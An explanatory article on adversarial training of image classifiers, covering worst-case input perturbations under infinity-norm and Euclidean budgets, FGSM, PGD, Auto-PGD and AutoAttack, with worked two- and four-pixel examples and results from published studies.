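# Finding the worst-case input perturbation under an infinity-norm budget during training

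## What is the worst-case perturbation, and why does training look for it?

Adversarial training teaches a machine-learning model to keep its answer when someone makes a small, deliberate change to its input. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which are neural networks that assign a picture one of a fixed list of labels, such as "horse" or "truck". An ordinary classifier can label almost every picture in a test set correctly and still mislabel a copy in which each colour value has shifted by an amount too small for a person to notice. The altered picture is called an adversarial example, and the change is called a perturbation, written δ. Before each update to the network, adversarial training searches for a harmful perturbation of each picture, and the network then learns from the perturbed picture.

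### The loss and its two gradients

A picture reaches the network as a list of numbers x, one for each colour value, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. In CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes that serves as the usual testing ground, a picture has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so x has 3,072 entries. The network turns x into a score zᵢ for each class i, and the scores give probabilities:

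pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The cross-entropy loss is −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the network gives to the correct class y. The loss is near 0 when p_y is near 1, 0.69 when p_y is 0.5, and 2.3 when p_y is 0.1.

The network's behaviour depends on its weights θ, which number in the millions. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights shows how fast the loss changes as each weight changes, with the picture held fixed. Ordinary training lowers the loss by moving the weights against this gradient. Carrying the same calculation back one more stage gives the gradient with respect to the input, which shows how fast the loss changes with each colour value when the weights are fixed. Moving x slightly along this second gradient raises the loss.

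Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write the input gradient out as

∇ₓ loss = −(1 − p_y) ∇ₓ z_y + Σ_{i≠y} pᵢ ∇ₓ zᵢ

The first term pushes the score of the correct class down, and the rest push the other scores up. As p_y approaches 1, every term shrinks towards zero, so a very confident network has almost no gradient for an attack to follow, even if a harmful perturbation is close by. This is one form of gradient masking, in which gradient-based attacks fail although harmful perturbations exist.

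### How far a perturbation may go

The perturbation δ needs a limit, because otherwise it could replace the horse with a truck. This limit is the budget ε, the maximum size of δ as measured by a norm. The infinity norm, ‖δ‖∞, is the largest absolute change in any single entry. The Euclidean norm, ‖δ‖₂, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) uses the customary CIFAR-10 budgets of 8/255 in the infinity norm and 128/255 in the Euclidean norm. The infinity-norm budget allows all 3,072 colour values to change at once, each by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, or about 3% of the range. The Euclidean budget limits the combined change, so a large change to one pixel leaves less room for changes to the others.

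Image researchers settled on the infinity norm partly by custom and partly because of an argument from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. A file that stores 8 bits per colour value discards differences smaller than 1/255 of the range. A sensible classifier should therefore give the same answer for two inputs that differ by less than this in every entry, and a bound on every entry is a bound on the infinity norm. The argument supports the choice of norm better than the customary size of the bound, which is eight times the precision of the file. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, adopted the same norm as a "natural notion" of adversarial change while calling for fuller measures of perceptual similarity. Of 49 models that Croce and Hein took from recent papers on defences,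 43 were trained for robustness in the infinity norm and 6 in the Euclidean norm.

### When a small change alters the label

The budget is a proxy for the requirement that the correct label stay the same, which nobody knows how to write down. Training depends on this requirement because the perturbed picture keeps the original's label. Goodfellow and colleagues describe this as a heuristic labeller that copies labels from nearby points.

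The assumption fails for large budgets. As Mądry and colleagues point out, anyone who may change every value by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey. The assumption can also fail well below 0.5, as Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues showed in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). They used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits for which researchers had adopted budgets of 0.3 and 0.4 because the images are nearly black and white. They tried to turn one digit into another within those budgets and asked 40 people to label the results. An automated method changed the label people gave in 21% of cases at 0.3 and 37% at 0.4. When one of the researchers edited the digits by hand, the figures were 26% and 88%.

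A network with a mathematical proof of at least 87% accuracy on the test set under any perturbation of up to 0.4 agreed with the human labels on only 12% of the handmade digits. The proof was sound, but the network kept giving its original answers, as the proof required, after the changes to the digits had made those answers wrong.

The usual budget on CIFAR-10 is far smaller, about 0.03, but the problem remains to some extent. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimated from a small human study in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that about 10% of the images produced by a strong attack on their best model no longer fitted their labels. People scored near 90%, which suggests that a perfect score is the wrong target at this budget. A better measure of distance would help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one that always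 places images of the same class nearer than images of another class is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier.

### From a curiosity to an objective

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They chose a wrong label and used a general-purpose optimiser called L-BFGS to look for the smallest Euclidean change to the input that would make the network return it. They also added such examples to the training of a small digit classifier. Its test error was below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a network of the same size trained with only a standard penalty on large weights. The search was too slow for wider use. Goodfellow and colleagues instead fixed the size of the change and looked for the change of that size that raises the loss most. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) approximated this change using a single input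 gradient, which made adversarial training practical.

Mądry and colleagues then wrote down the general objective that most later work shares:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here L is the loss and E is an average over pictures and their labels. The worst-case perturbation is the one within the budget that gives the highest loss with the network's current weights. The inner maximum is that loss, and the attempt to find the perturbation is called the inner search. The outer minimum selects the weights whose worst-case loss is lowest on average. In practice, x + δ must also be a valid picture, with every value between 0 and 1.

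A picture of two pixels is enough to show what the inner maximum is. Let a and b be the changes to the first and second pixel, each at most 0.1 in size, and let the loss be

1 + 2a + b − k·b²

where k sets how sharply the loss bends: k = 15 for mild curvature, k = 40 for strong. With no change the loss is 1. The input gradient at that point is (2, 1) for either value of k, because the squared term is flat at b = 0, so the local slope favours raising both pixels. For the first pixel that is good advice all the way to the limit, a = 0.1. For the second, the loss climbs only until b = 1/(2k) and then turns down. The worst-case perturbation is therefore (0.1, 0.033) under mild curvature, with a loss of about 1.217, and (0.1, 0.0125) under strong curvature, with a loss of about 1.206. A few lines of algebra settle the matter here. For a real network the exact maximum is out of practical reach,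 and training makes do with an approximate search.

Training looks for the worst-case perturbation because random changes of the same size give little protection. Goodfellow and colleagues tested random changes as a control. Their undefended digit network got 89.4% of FGSM examples wrong. A network of the same kind got 17.9% wrong after adversarial training, but 86.2% wrong after training with a random choice of +ε or −ε at each pixel. The test used the same one-step attack as the adversarial training, so the 17.9% figure makes that network look more robust than it is, but random noise still clearly failed as a defense. Random changes have no preferred direction, so their effects on the network's output mostly cancel, while a harmful perturbation makes thousands of small effects add up.

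The maximum loss also gives a guarantee that an average over random perturbations cannot. If the worst-case loss at a picture is below log 2, about 0.69, the correct class keeps more than half the probability under every allowed perturbation, so the network's answer cannot change. This guarantee requires the true maximum, because a search that stops short of it underestimates the worst-case loss.

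### One training step and what it costs

A training step begins with a batch of labelled pictures, often 128 of them. The weights stay frozen during the search for each picture's perturbation δ, which starts at zero or at a random point within the budget. The network computes the loss at x + δ, a backward pass gives the gradient with respect to the input, and δ moves in the direction that increases the loss. If δ has left the budget, a projection brings it back. Projected gradient descent with k steps, or PGD-k, repeats this k times, and under an infinity-norm budget each step uses only the signs of the gradient. Training then adds the final δ to x and keeps the label y. The network computes the loss on the perturbed batch, a backward pass gives the gradient with respect to the weights, and the weights move in the direction that reduces the loss. By the next time the same picture comes up,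 the weights have changed, so the search starts over. *Adversarial Training*, a survey by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), organises a large variety of methods around this sequence.

The update treats δ as a constant, although a change in the weights would also change which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the loss is smooth and the inner maximum is exact, since the weight gradient at that maximum then gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Neural networks don't quite meet either condition, because their components have kinks and the search for δ is approximate. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on experiments, in which the loss on perturbed images fell steadily during training.

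Training computation is naturally measured in passes, where one pass is a forward and backward computation through the network. Ordinary training needs one pass per step. *An SDE Framework for Adversarial Training, with Convergence and Robustness Analysis* (Gu and Guo, 2021) gives an algorithm for adversarial training that takes K gradient steps on the input and then one on the weights, so each training step needs K + 1 passes. A one-step search therefore doubles the computation, and a ten-step search multiplies it by eleven. In the basic CIFAR-10 set-up of Gowal and colleagues, which has 78,000 training steps and a ten-step search, adversarial training needs 858,000 passes, compared with 78,000 for ordinary training.

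A search pass takes less compute than a pass that updates the weights, because it needs no gradient for them. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training iteration with a ten-step search takes 9 times as much compute as an ordinary one. Clock time also depends on hardware and code. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) reports 6,954 seconds for multi-step training on CIFAR-10 and 1,996 for training on FGSM, a ratio of about 3.5. The search accounts for most of both the compute and the time, which has driven a decade of attempts to make it more efficient.

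### Clean and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test pictures that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly when an attack may perturb each picture within a budget. Robust accuracy is always measured with a particular attack, and a weak attack can miss perturbations that would fool the network. The measured value can therefore be higher than the true robust accuracy but not lower, because each successful attack proves that the network fails on that picture.

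The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. At a budget of 8/255, its robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20. The budget matters at least as much as the attack. Croce and Hein tested one network, with a clean accuracy of 91%, under the same set of attacks at two budgets. Its robust accuracy was 48.0% at 4/255 and 9.9% at 8/255. Readers therefore can't tell whether a defence with 50% robust accuracy is good or worthless without knowing the attack and the budget.

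Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a remedy, and it has become the usual test of robustness, in part through the public leaderboard RobustBench. It consists of four attacks with fixed settings, which prevents accidental bad tuning. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size. One of these maximizes the cross-entropy loss. The other maximizes a loss that stays the same when all the scores are multiplied by a constant, which protects the attack against the vanishing gradients of an overconfident network. The third attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and no gradients. A picture counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. The variety is useful because a network can resist one attack much better than the full set. For example, one network with nearly vanished gradients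 kept 79.7% accuracy against the cross-entropy attack alone and 40.2% against all four.

Croce and Hein offer AutoAttack as a "minimal test" and do not claim that it finds every harmful perturbation. Even so, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the published figure for 48 of the 49 models, and lower by more than ten percentage points for 13 of them. The network of Mądry and colleagues fell from a reported 47.0% to 44.0%. Another network, with a reported 66.9% at the same budget of 8/255, fell to 26.9%. It had been about 20 points ahead of the Mądry network on the published figures, but was about 17 points behind when both were tested with the same attack.

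## How do the infinity and Euclidean norms change which perturbation is worst?

Over a small enough distance, a network's loss changes almost in a straight line:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ

Here g is the input gradient at x, and g·δ is the sum of the products gᵢδᵢ over all d input values. If the loss were linear, the worst perturbation would have an exact formula that depends on the norm defining the budget. Gradient-based attacks use this formula to choose their steps.

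### The worst perturbation of a linear loss

Under an infinity-norm budget, each δᵢ may take any value from −ε to ε, regardless of the other entries. The sum g·δ is therefore largest when each of its terms is largest, so every input value should move by the full ε in the direction of its gradient:

δ = ε·sign(g), with a rise in loss of ε(|g₁| + … + |g_d|) = ε‖g‖₁

For a linear approximation of the loss, the worst-case perturbation under an infinity-norm budget is the FGSM perturbation. It moves an input value with a tiny gradient exactly as far as one with a huge gradient. The sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries is its ℓ1 norm, ‖g‖₁.

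Under a Euclidean budget the entries share one allowance. The product g·δ equals ‖g‖₂‖δ‖₂ times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so the best choice is to point δ along g and use the whole length:

δ = ε·g/‖g‖₂, with a rise of ε‖g‖₂

Each value now moves in proportion to its gradient.

In both cases the rise is ε times a norm of g, and that norm is the dual of the one that limits δ. The dual norm of g, as *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* (2021) defines it, is the largest value that g·u can reach when u has size at most 1 in the original norm. The ℓ1 norm is the dual of the infinity norm, and the Euclidean norm is its own dual. Both budgets belong to a family, the ℓp norms, in which ‖δ‖ₚ = (Σ|δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p). Setting p = 2 gives the Euclidean norm, and letting p grow without limit gives the infinity norm. The dual of the ℓp norm is the ℓq norm with 1/p + 1/q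 = 1. Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, solved the linear problem for the whole family:

δᵢ = ε·sign(gᵢ)·(|gᵢ| / ‖g‖_q)^(q−1), with a rise of ε‖g‖_q

At p = 2 the exponent is 1, which gives the Euclidean answer. At p = 4 the exponent is 1/3, so an input value with eight times the gradient of another moves only twice as far. As p goes to infinity, q approaches 1 and the exponent approaches 0, so only the sign of each value's gradient matters. At p = 1, the entire budget goes to the single value with the steepest gradient.

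The solution need not be unique at the extremes, as *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) notes. Under an infinity-norm budget, a value whose gradient is exactly zero can move anywhere in its range without affecting a linear loss. With a curved loss, the best change to a value can lie inside the limit. In the two-pixel example, the best change to the second pixel is b = 1/(2k), which is below the limit of 0.1 and is where that pixel's gradient vanishes. If the loss curves upwards throughout the budget, its maximum lies on the boundary. Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, show that the worst perturbation then obeys the formula above, but with g as the gradient at x + δ, which is unknown until the search has found δ.

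### Four pixels, worked through

For g = (3, −1, 0.5, 0.1) and an infinity-norm budget of 0.1, the sign step has a Euclidean length of 0.1 × √4 = 0.2. The Euclidean step should have the same length for a fair comparison.

| Perturbation | Changes to the four values | Length | Rise in linear loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign step | 0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| Euclidean step | 0.187, −0.062, 0.031, 0.006 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
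| Euclidean step, clipped to 0.1 | 0.1, −0.062, 0.031, 0.006 | 0.12 | 0.38 |

The Euclidean step raises the loss more per unit of length because it mostly changes the first value, where the loss is steepest. But it changes that value by nearly twice the permitted amount. Clipping reduces this change to 0.1 and leaves the changes to the other values as they were, so they don't use the full 0.1 that the sign step would.

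A longer gradient step would use that room. If δ is g itself, clipping every entry to between −0.1 and 0.1 gives exactly the sign step. So for a linear loss, clipping a very long gradient step produces the sign step, and a shorter gradient step differs from it only in the entries that haven't reached the limit.

Those are the values with small gradients, whose signs are also the least reliable. Suppose noise changes the last entry of g from 0.1 to −0.1. The sign step turns by 60 degrees, while the Euclidean step turns by less than 4. With a linear loss, this error only reduces the increase in loss from 0.46 to 0.44. With a curved loss, it moves the search to a different corner of the budget, where the gradient may have changed. Mehouachi and Jabari point to this sensitivity as a weakness of the infinity norm.

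### The effect of dimension

An infinity-norm budget of ε confines the perturbed input to a box around x, and the sign step goes to one of its corners. Every entry of the perturbation then has size ε, so the corner is at a Euclidean distance of ε√d from x. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this distance is 0.0314 × √3072, or about 1.74, more than three times the usual Euclidean budget of 0.5. ImageNet images have about 150,000 input values each, so the corners are about 6 from x even at the smaller budget of 4/255.

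Each of the CIFAR-10 budgets allows some perturbations that the other forbids. A Euclidean budget of 0.5 allows one colour value to move by half its range, sixteen times the infinity-norm limit. Spreading the same budget evenly over all 3,072 values allows each to move by only about 2.3 on the scale of 0 to 255, which is below the infinity-norm limit of about 8.

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, worked out how the number of inputs affects the increase in loss from a perturbation. A neuron with d inputs usually starts with random weights of size about 1/√d, which keeps its output at a steady scale. Its gradient then has a Euclidean norm of about 1 for any d, but an ℓ1 norm of about d × 1/√d = √d, so the increase in loss from a sign step with fixed ε grows as √d. Goodfellow and colleagues had expected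 it to grow in proportion to d because they did not account for the weights shrinking as d increases. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove the √d law for most standard image networks before training. In their experiments it persisted after ordinary and adversarial training, though stronger penalties on the gradient weakened it.

One proposal for comparing norms fairly is to set budgets of εₚ = ε∞·d^(1/p), where d is the number of input values. This keeps the typical change per input value the same, and vulnerability then grows with d at the same rate in every norm. Under this rule, the Euclidean budget for CIFAR-10 would be 1.74, but researchers usually use 0.5. Comparing the two usual budgets therefore changes both the shape and the size of the set of allowed perturbations.

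### How far apart the two answers point

The angle θ between the sign step and the Euclidean step follows from their inner product. The product of g with sign(g) is ‖g‖₁, and sign(g) has length √d when no entry is zero, so

cos θ = ‖g‖₁ / (‖g‖₂√d)

Mehouachi and Jabari rewrite this using the participation ratio, which they adapt from a quantity that physicists use to count how many sites an electron effectively occupies:

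PR = (‖g‖₁ / ‖g‖₂)², so that cos θ = √(PR/d)

The ratio is the effective number of input values that contribute to the gradient. It equals d when all the entries have the same size, which makes the two steps coincide, and approaches 1 when a single entry dominates. In the four-pixel example, PR is about 2.1 and the angle is 44 degrees. For a CIFAR-10 picture whose gradient entries followed a bell curve around zero, PR would be about 1,960 out of 3,072 and the angle 37 degrees. If nearly all of that picture's gradient were in one value, the angle would approach 89 degrees. For p between 2 and infinity, the ℓp steps lie between the Euclidean and infinity-norm steps, and their angle from the Euclidean step widens steadily as p rises. Mehouachi and Jabari use this in adaptive ℓp-FGSM, a one-step method that picks p for each picture.

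To first order, the participation ratio (PR) also determines which of the usual CIFAR-10 budgets raises the loss more. The infinity-norm budget raises it by (8/255)‖g‖₁ and the Euclidean budget by (128/255)‖g‖₂. The first increase is larger when ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂ is above 16, or equivalently when PR is above 256. For the bell-curve gradient, the infinity-norm attack raises the loss almost three times as much as the Euclidean attack. If only a few dozen gradient values are nonzero, the Euclidean attack raises it more.

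Training on one of these perturbations also changes the gradient. Lyu and colleagues substitute the linear solution into the training objective and obtain the ordinary loss plus ε‖g‖_q, a penalty on the dual norm of the gradient. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues observe that for the Euclidean budget this is close to double backpropagation, a 1991 technique meant to improve ordinary accuracy. Removing the last entry of (3, −1, 0.5, 0.1) lowers ‖g‖₁ by 0.1 but ‖g‖₂ by less than 0.002, so infinity-norm training penalizes tiny sensitivities much more than Euclidean training does. Lyu and colleagues thought the ℓ1 penalty unnatural because it does not treat all directions in the input space alike. They preferred p = 2, although their main results for it are accuracies on unaltered MNIST and CIFAR-10 images.

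### Four separate choices of norm

A search uses a norm to set the budget, choose the direction of each step, bring δ back within the budget after the step, and compare gradients. Researchers usually use the same norm for the step as for the budget, but they don't have to.

Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, describe the usual step as steepest ascent. At the current point, the search solves the linear problem again with a small step size α in place of ε. The resulting step is α·sign(g) under the infinity norm and α·g/‖g‖₂ under the Euclidean norm. Neither step's length depends on the size of the gradient. A raw-gradient step, αg, shrinks with the gradient, which is typically too small at unperturbed images for such steps to make good progress.

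The projection then moves δ to the nearest permitted point, measured by Euclidean distance even when the budget uses the infinity norm. For the infinity-norm box, it clips δ by setting entries above ε to ε and entries below −ε to −ε, leaving the rest unchanged. For a Euclidean budget, it multiplies the whole vector by ε/‖δ‖₂ if its length exceeds ε. Clipping can change the direction of δ, which rescaling preserves, but it suits a box better. In the four-pixel example, the overlong Euclidean step raises the loss by 0.38 when clipped, but would raise it by only 0.34 if the whole step were shrunk until its first entry reached 0.1.

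Comparing gradients at two points, such as x and x + δ, also requires choosing a norm. Suppose the gradient changes by 1 in a single input value, or by 1/√3072 in each of 3,072 values. Both changes have a Euclidean norm of 1, but their ℓ1 norms are 1 and about 55. Under an infinity-norm budget, the spread-out change can therefore alter the predicted loss about 55 times as much. CURE, a training method that penalises changes in the gradient, uses the Euclidean norm and so treats the two changes as equal.

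### Sign steps against raw gradients

Sign steps discard the relative sizes of the gradient entries. That is optimal for a single step on a linear loss, but an attack that takes several steps on a curved loss might make use of the sizes. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking PGD Attack*, compared three rules inside the same infinity-norm budget. One was the standard sign step with clipping. Another added the raw gradient and clipped after every step. Their own rule, raw gradient descent (RGD), keeps a running total h that may leave the budget:

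h ← h + α·∇L(x + clip(h))

The network receives only the clipped version of h, but h itself still reflects how strongly earlier gradients pushed each value. Ordinary clipping puts a value that went far past its limit and one that just reached it at the same point, so a modest opposing gradient moves both back inside. In RGD, the value that earlier gradients pushed harder stays at its limit for longer.

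The researchers attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with seven steps at 8/255, after tuning the step size for each rule. RGD was slightly stronger than the sign attack, leaving 42.88% robust accuracy compared with 43.19%. The clipped raw attack was weaker than both, leaving 44.54%. The sign attack pushed 86.9% of the input values to their limits, while clipped raw steps pushed 59.1% to their limits and left many values stuck near zero.

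Yang and colleagues attribute the success of sign steps to these larger movements and support this explanation with a theorem about a small network. The theorem gives only an upper bound on how much the loss can rise in one step, so it allows larger movements to raise the loss more but does not show that they will. RGD is a counterexample to any simple version of this explanation, because it was the strongest attack even though only 70.6% of values were at their limits.

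Across 19 combinations of network and budget on three image collections, RGD was never weaker than the sign attack, but its largest advantage was 1.15 percentage points. Clipped raw steps were weaker than sign steps in 15 of the 19, and at 16/255 the gap reached almost five points on one network. At 4/255 the three rules were about equal. RGD's lead over sign steps also shrank as the number of steps rose from 5 to 20. Sign steps are also easier to tune, because their sensible step sizes are simple fractions or small multiples of ε, while the search for a good raw step size ran from 1 to at least 30,000.

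The same paper reports much larger benefits when RGD generates the training perturbations. With ten-step searches, a residual network reached 47.16% robust accuracy with RGD and 38.15% with sign steps. A small convolutional network gained 16.76 points with five-step searches but only 1.68 with ten. An attack that is at most about a point stronger seems unlikely to account for gains of 9 or 17 points, and the networks trained with sign steps may have been poor baselines. The evaluation used a ten-step attack rather than AutoAttack, so the networks need to be tested against a stronger attack before the training result is evidence against sign steps.

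### Does robustness carry over from one norm to the other?

A network that resists one kind of perturbation is not guaranteed to resist the other, because training lowers the loss only within the budget it uses. Maini and colleagues measured how much resistance carries over by training separate networks under each norm and attacking all of them with both kinds of perturbation. They used several attacks per norm, most with ten random restarts, on the first 1,000 test images.

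| Training | Clean accuracy | Under infinity-norm attacks | Under Euclidean attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, infinity norm | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% |
| MNIST, infinity norm | 99.1% | 90.3% | 13.6% |
| MNIST, Euclidean | 99.2% | 0.4% | 69.2% |

The budgets were 0.03 and 0.5 on CIFAR-10, and 0.3 and 2.0 on MNIST.

On CIFAR-10, infinity-norm training came within about four points of Euclidean training under Euclidean attacks, while Euclidean training lost more than 22 points under infinity-norm attacks. The sizes of the budgets could explain this gap. The corners of the infinity-norm box lie at a Euclidean distance of 1.66 from the picture, so infinity-norm training allowed perturbations up to about three times as long as the Euclidean attacks, whereas Euclidean training used none longer than 0.5. The network with Euclidean training also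 kept more of its clean accuracy, as one would expect from an easier training task.

MNIST did not show the same pattern, although length alone would predict it, since the corners lie 8.4 away and the Euclidean budget is 2.0. The infinity-norm network's accuracy fell to 13.6%. Many of its first-layer filters had a single large weight, which lets them act as thresholds on individual pixels. Thresholds suit digits that are nearly black and white, because a change of up to 0.3 can leave a pixel on the same side of the threshold. A Euclidean attack can change a few pixels by much more and push them across it.

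The thresholds also kept gradient-based tests from detecting the weakness. A Euclidean version of PGD left the network with 68.8% accuracy, almost the same as that of the network trained for that norm. The Boundary Attack, which uses only the network's answers and no gradients, cut accuracy to 18.2%. Estimates of how well robustness carries over between norms are therefore unusually sensitive to the choice of attack. Even on CIFAR-10, two implementations of infinity-norm PGD left the Euclidean-trained network with 48.4% and 28.5% accuracy.

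Mehouachi and Jabari found a similar weakness in one-step training with p = 2 or p = 4, which gave only 20 to 40% accuracy against a 50-step infinity-norm attack at 8/255. But they used ε = 8/255 for every p, so the training perturbation had a Euclidean length of 0.031 at p = 2, compared with 1.74 for the infinity norm. The result is therefore weak evidence about the effect of the Euclidean budget's shape at a comparable size.

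A search can also use several norms at once. At each step, the multi steepest descent method of Maini and colleagues tries an infinity-norm, a Euclidean and an ℓ1 step, projects each onto its own budget, and keeps the one with the highest loss. On CIFAR-10, the trained network had 48.0% accuracy under infinity-norm attacks and 64.3% under Euclidean ones, close to or better than networks trained for each norm alone. On MNIST, it had 67.9% accuracy under Euclidean attacks but 62.7% under infinity-norm attacks, compared with 90.3% for the network trained for the infinity norm alone.

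## How does a multi-step attack search the budget?

A sign step is the best possible move when the loss is linear in the input, but the gradient of a real network changes as the input moves. A multi-step attack therefore takes a short step, computes the gradient again at the new point, and repeats. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard multi-step method, and *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training* (Yi, Lai and Li, 2026) still describes it as the most widely used inner search. It is called "descent" because it lowers the negative of the loss, which is the same as raising the loss.

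### The algorithm

For a picture x, a budget ε, a step size α and k steps, PGD under the infinity norm runs as follows:

1. Draw each entry of δ at random between −ε and ε.
2. Compute g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, at x + δ.
3. Add α·sign(g) to δ.
4. Clip every entry of δ to the range from −ε to ε.
5. Clip every entry of x + δ to the range from 0 to 1, and adjust δ to match.
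6. Repeat from 2 until k steps are complete, then return δ.

The random start gives the search a different path each time it attacks the same picture. It also avoids taking the first gradient at x, where the loss may be unusually flat. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, had introduced a version that starts at x, which they called the basic iterative method. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), which documents a software library of attacks, treats that method as infinity-norm PGD without the random start.

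The first clip keeps the perturbation within the budget. Its range is always centred on the original picture, because a range centred on the latest picture would let δ keep growing by α at every step. The second clip keeps the result a valid picture, which often shrinks the search space. At a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, a colour value of 0.99 can fall by the full 0.031 but rise by only 0.01. A black pixel in an MNIST digit can't get darker, so it loses half of the range the budget allows.

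### A run on two pixels

In the two-pixel example with mild curvature, the loss is 1 + 2a + b − 15b². FGSM raises both pixels by the full 0.1 allowed, which gives a loss of 1.15. This overshoots the value of b that maximizes the loss by so much that leaving the second pixel unchanged would have given a higher loss, 1.2.

PGD with a step size of 0.04 recomputes the gradient at each step. The slope for the first pixel is always 2, and the slope for the second is 1 − 30b. For simplicity, the run starts at zero instead of a random point.

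| Steps taken | Position (a, b) | Slope for b | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | (0.04, 0.04) | −0.2 | 1.096 |
| 2 | (0.08, 0) | 1 | 1.160 |
| 3 | (0.1, 0.04) | −0.2 | 1.216 |
| 4 | (0.1, 0) | 1 | 1.200 |

The third step would take a to 0.12, but the clip returns it to 0.1. After three steps the loss is 1.216, close to the true maximum of about 1.217 at b = 0.033. A fourth step lowers the loss again. From then on, a stays at its limit while b alternates between 0 and 0.04.

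This back-and-forth happens because a sign step has the same length however small the slope is. The search therefore ends up within α of the best b, and more steps of the same size bring it no closer. In this example, the loss falls short of the maximum by 15 times the squared distance from the peak, so the shortfall is at most 0.024 for a step of 0.04 and 0.0015 for a step of 0.01.

Steps can also be too small, because the first pixel still has to reach its limit. Three steps of 0.04 cover 0.12, which is enough to get there from the centre. From a random start at a = −0.1, the same three steps reach only a = 0.02.

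### Choosing the step size, the number of steps and the restarts

An input value can travel at most the step size multiplied by the number of steps. It needs to travel ε to reach a limit from the centre of its range, and may need to travel 2ε from a random start. Kurakin and colleagues started at the centre and moved each value by 1 on the 0 to 255 scale at each step. For budgets up to 16, the number of steps was 1.25ε, which is ten steps at a budget of 8. Mądry and colleagues used a step size of 2.5ε/100 in their later tests with 100 steps. The total distance of 2.5ε is enough to reach the edge of the budget from any start and then move some way along it.

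The settings below include those from *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the TRADES training method.

| Search | Budget | Steps | Step size | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST training | 0.3 | 40 | 0.01 | 1.3ε |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 training | 8/255 | 7 | 2/255 | 1.75ε |
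| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 test | 8/255 | 20 | 2/255 | 5ε |
| Zhang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 training | 0.031 | 10 | 0.007 | 2.3ε |
| Zhang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 test | 0.031 | 20 | 0.003 | 1.9ε |
| Gowal and colleagues, CIFAR-10 training | 8/255 | 10 | 2/255 | 2.5ε |

The seven-step search of Mądry and colleagues is slightly too short to cross the whole range. With a uniformly random start, about one value in eight begins too far from the opposite limit to reach it, and stops at most 2/255 short. The MNIST search covers even less relative to its budget, but most MNIST pixels are nearly black or white, so their valid range is only about 0.3 wide and forty steps of 0.01 can cross it.

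Searches during training usually take seven to ten steps on CIFAR-10. Gowal and colleagues warn that using fewer than seven steps often produces networks with masked gradients, and they found no significant benefit from using more than ten. Each search also uses a single random start. Mądry and colleagues reason that several starts per batch are unnecessary because each image gets a new start in every epoch, or full pass through the training set.

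Testers cannot rely on later epochs, so they run more steps from several starts and count a picture as robust only if every run fails. On the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy was 93.2% under 40 steps from one start and 90.4% under 40 steps from each of 20 starts. With 100 steps, it was 91.8% from one start and 89.3% from 20. The 100-step attack with 20 starts takes 2,000 passes per picture, fifty times as many as the training search. Gowal and colleagues test with two attacks of 100 steps and five restarts each, then a third of 200 steps and ten restarts.

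### How Auto-PGD shrinks its steps

A large step crosses the budget quickly but then keeps overshooting the peak of the loss, while a small one settles near the peak but may spend most of the run getting there. An attack can get both benefits by starting with a large step and shrinking it at the right time. Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD, the version of PGD that AutoAttack uses, to do this. They objected that a fixed step doesn't adjust to the search's progress and that the loss it reaches levels off after a few iterations, so a long run may be hardly stronger than a short one.

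Auto-PGD begins with a step size of 2ε, which is enough to carry any value from one limit to the other. At set checkpoints it halves the step if either of two conditions holds:

- The loss rose on fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint.
- The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

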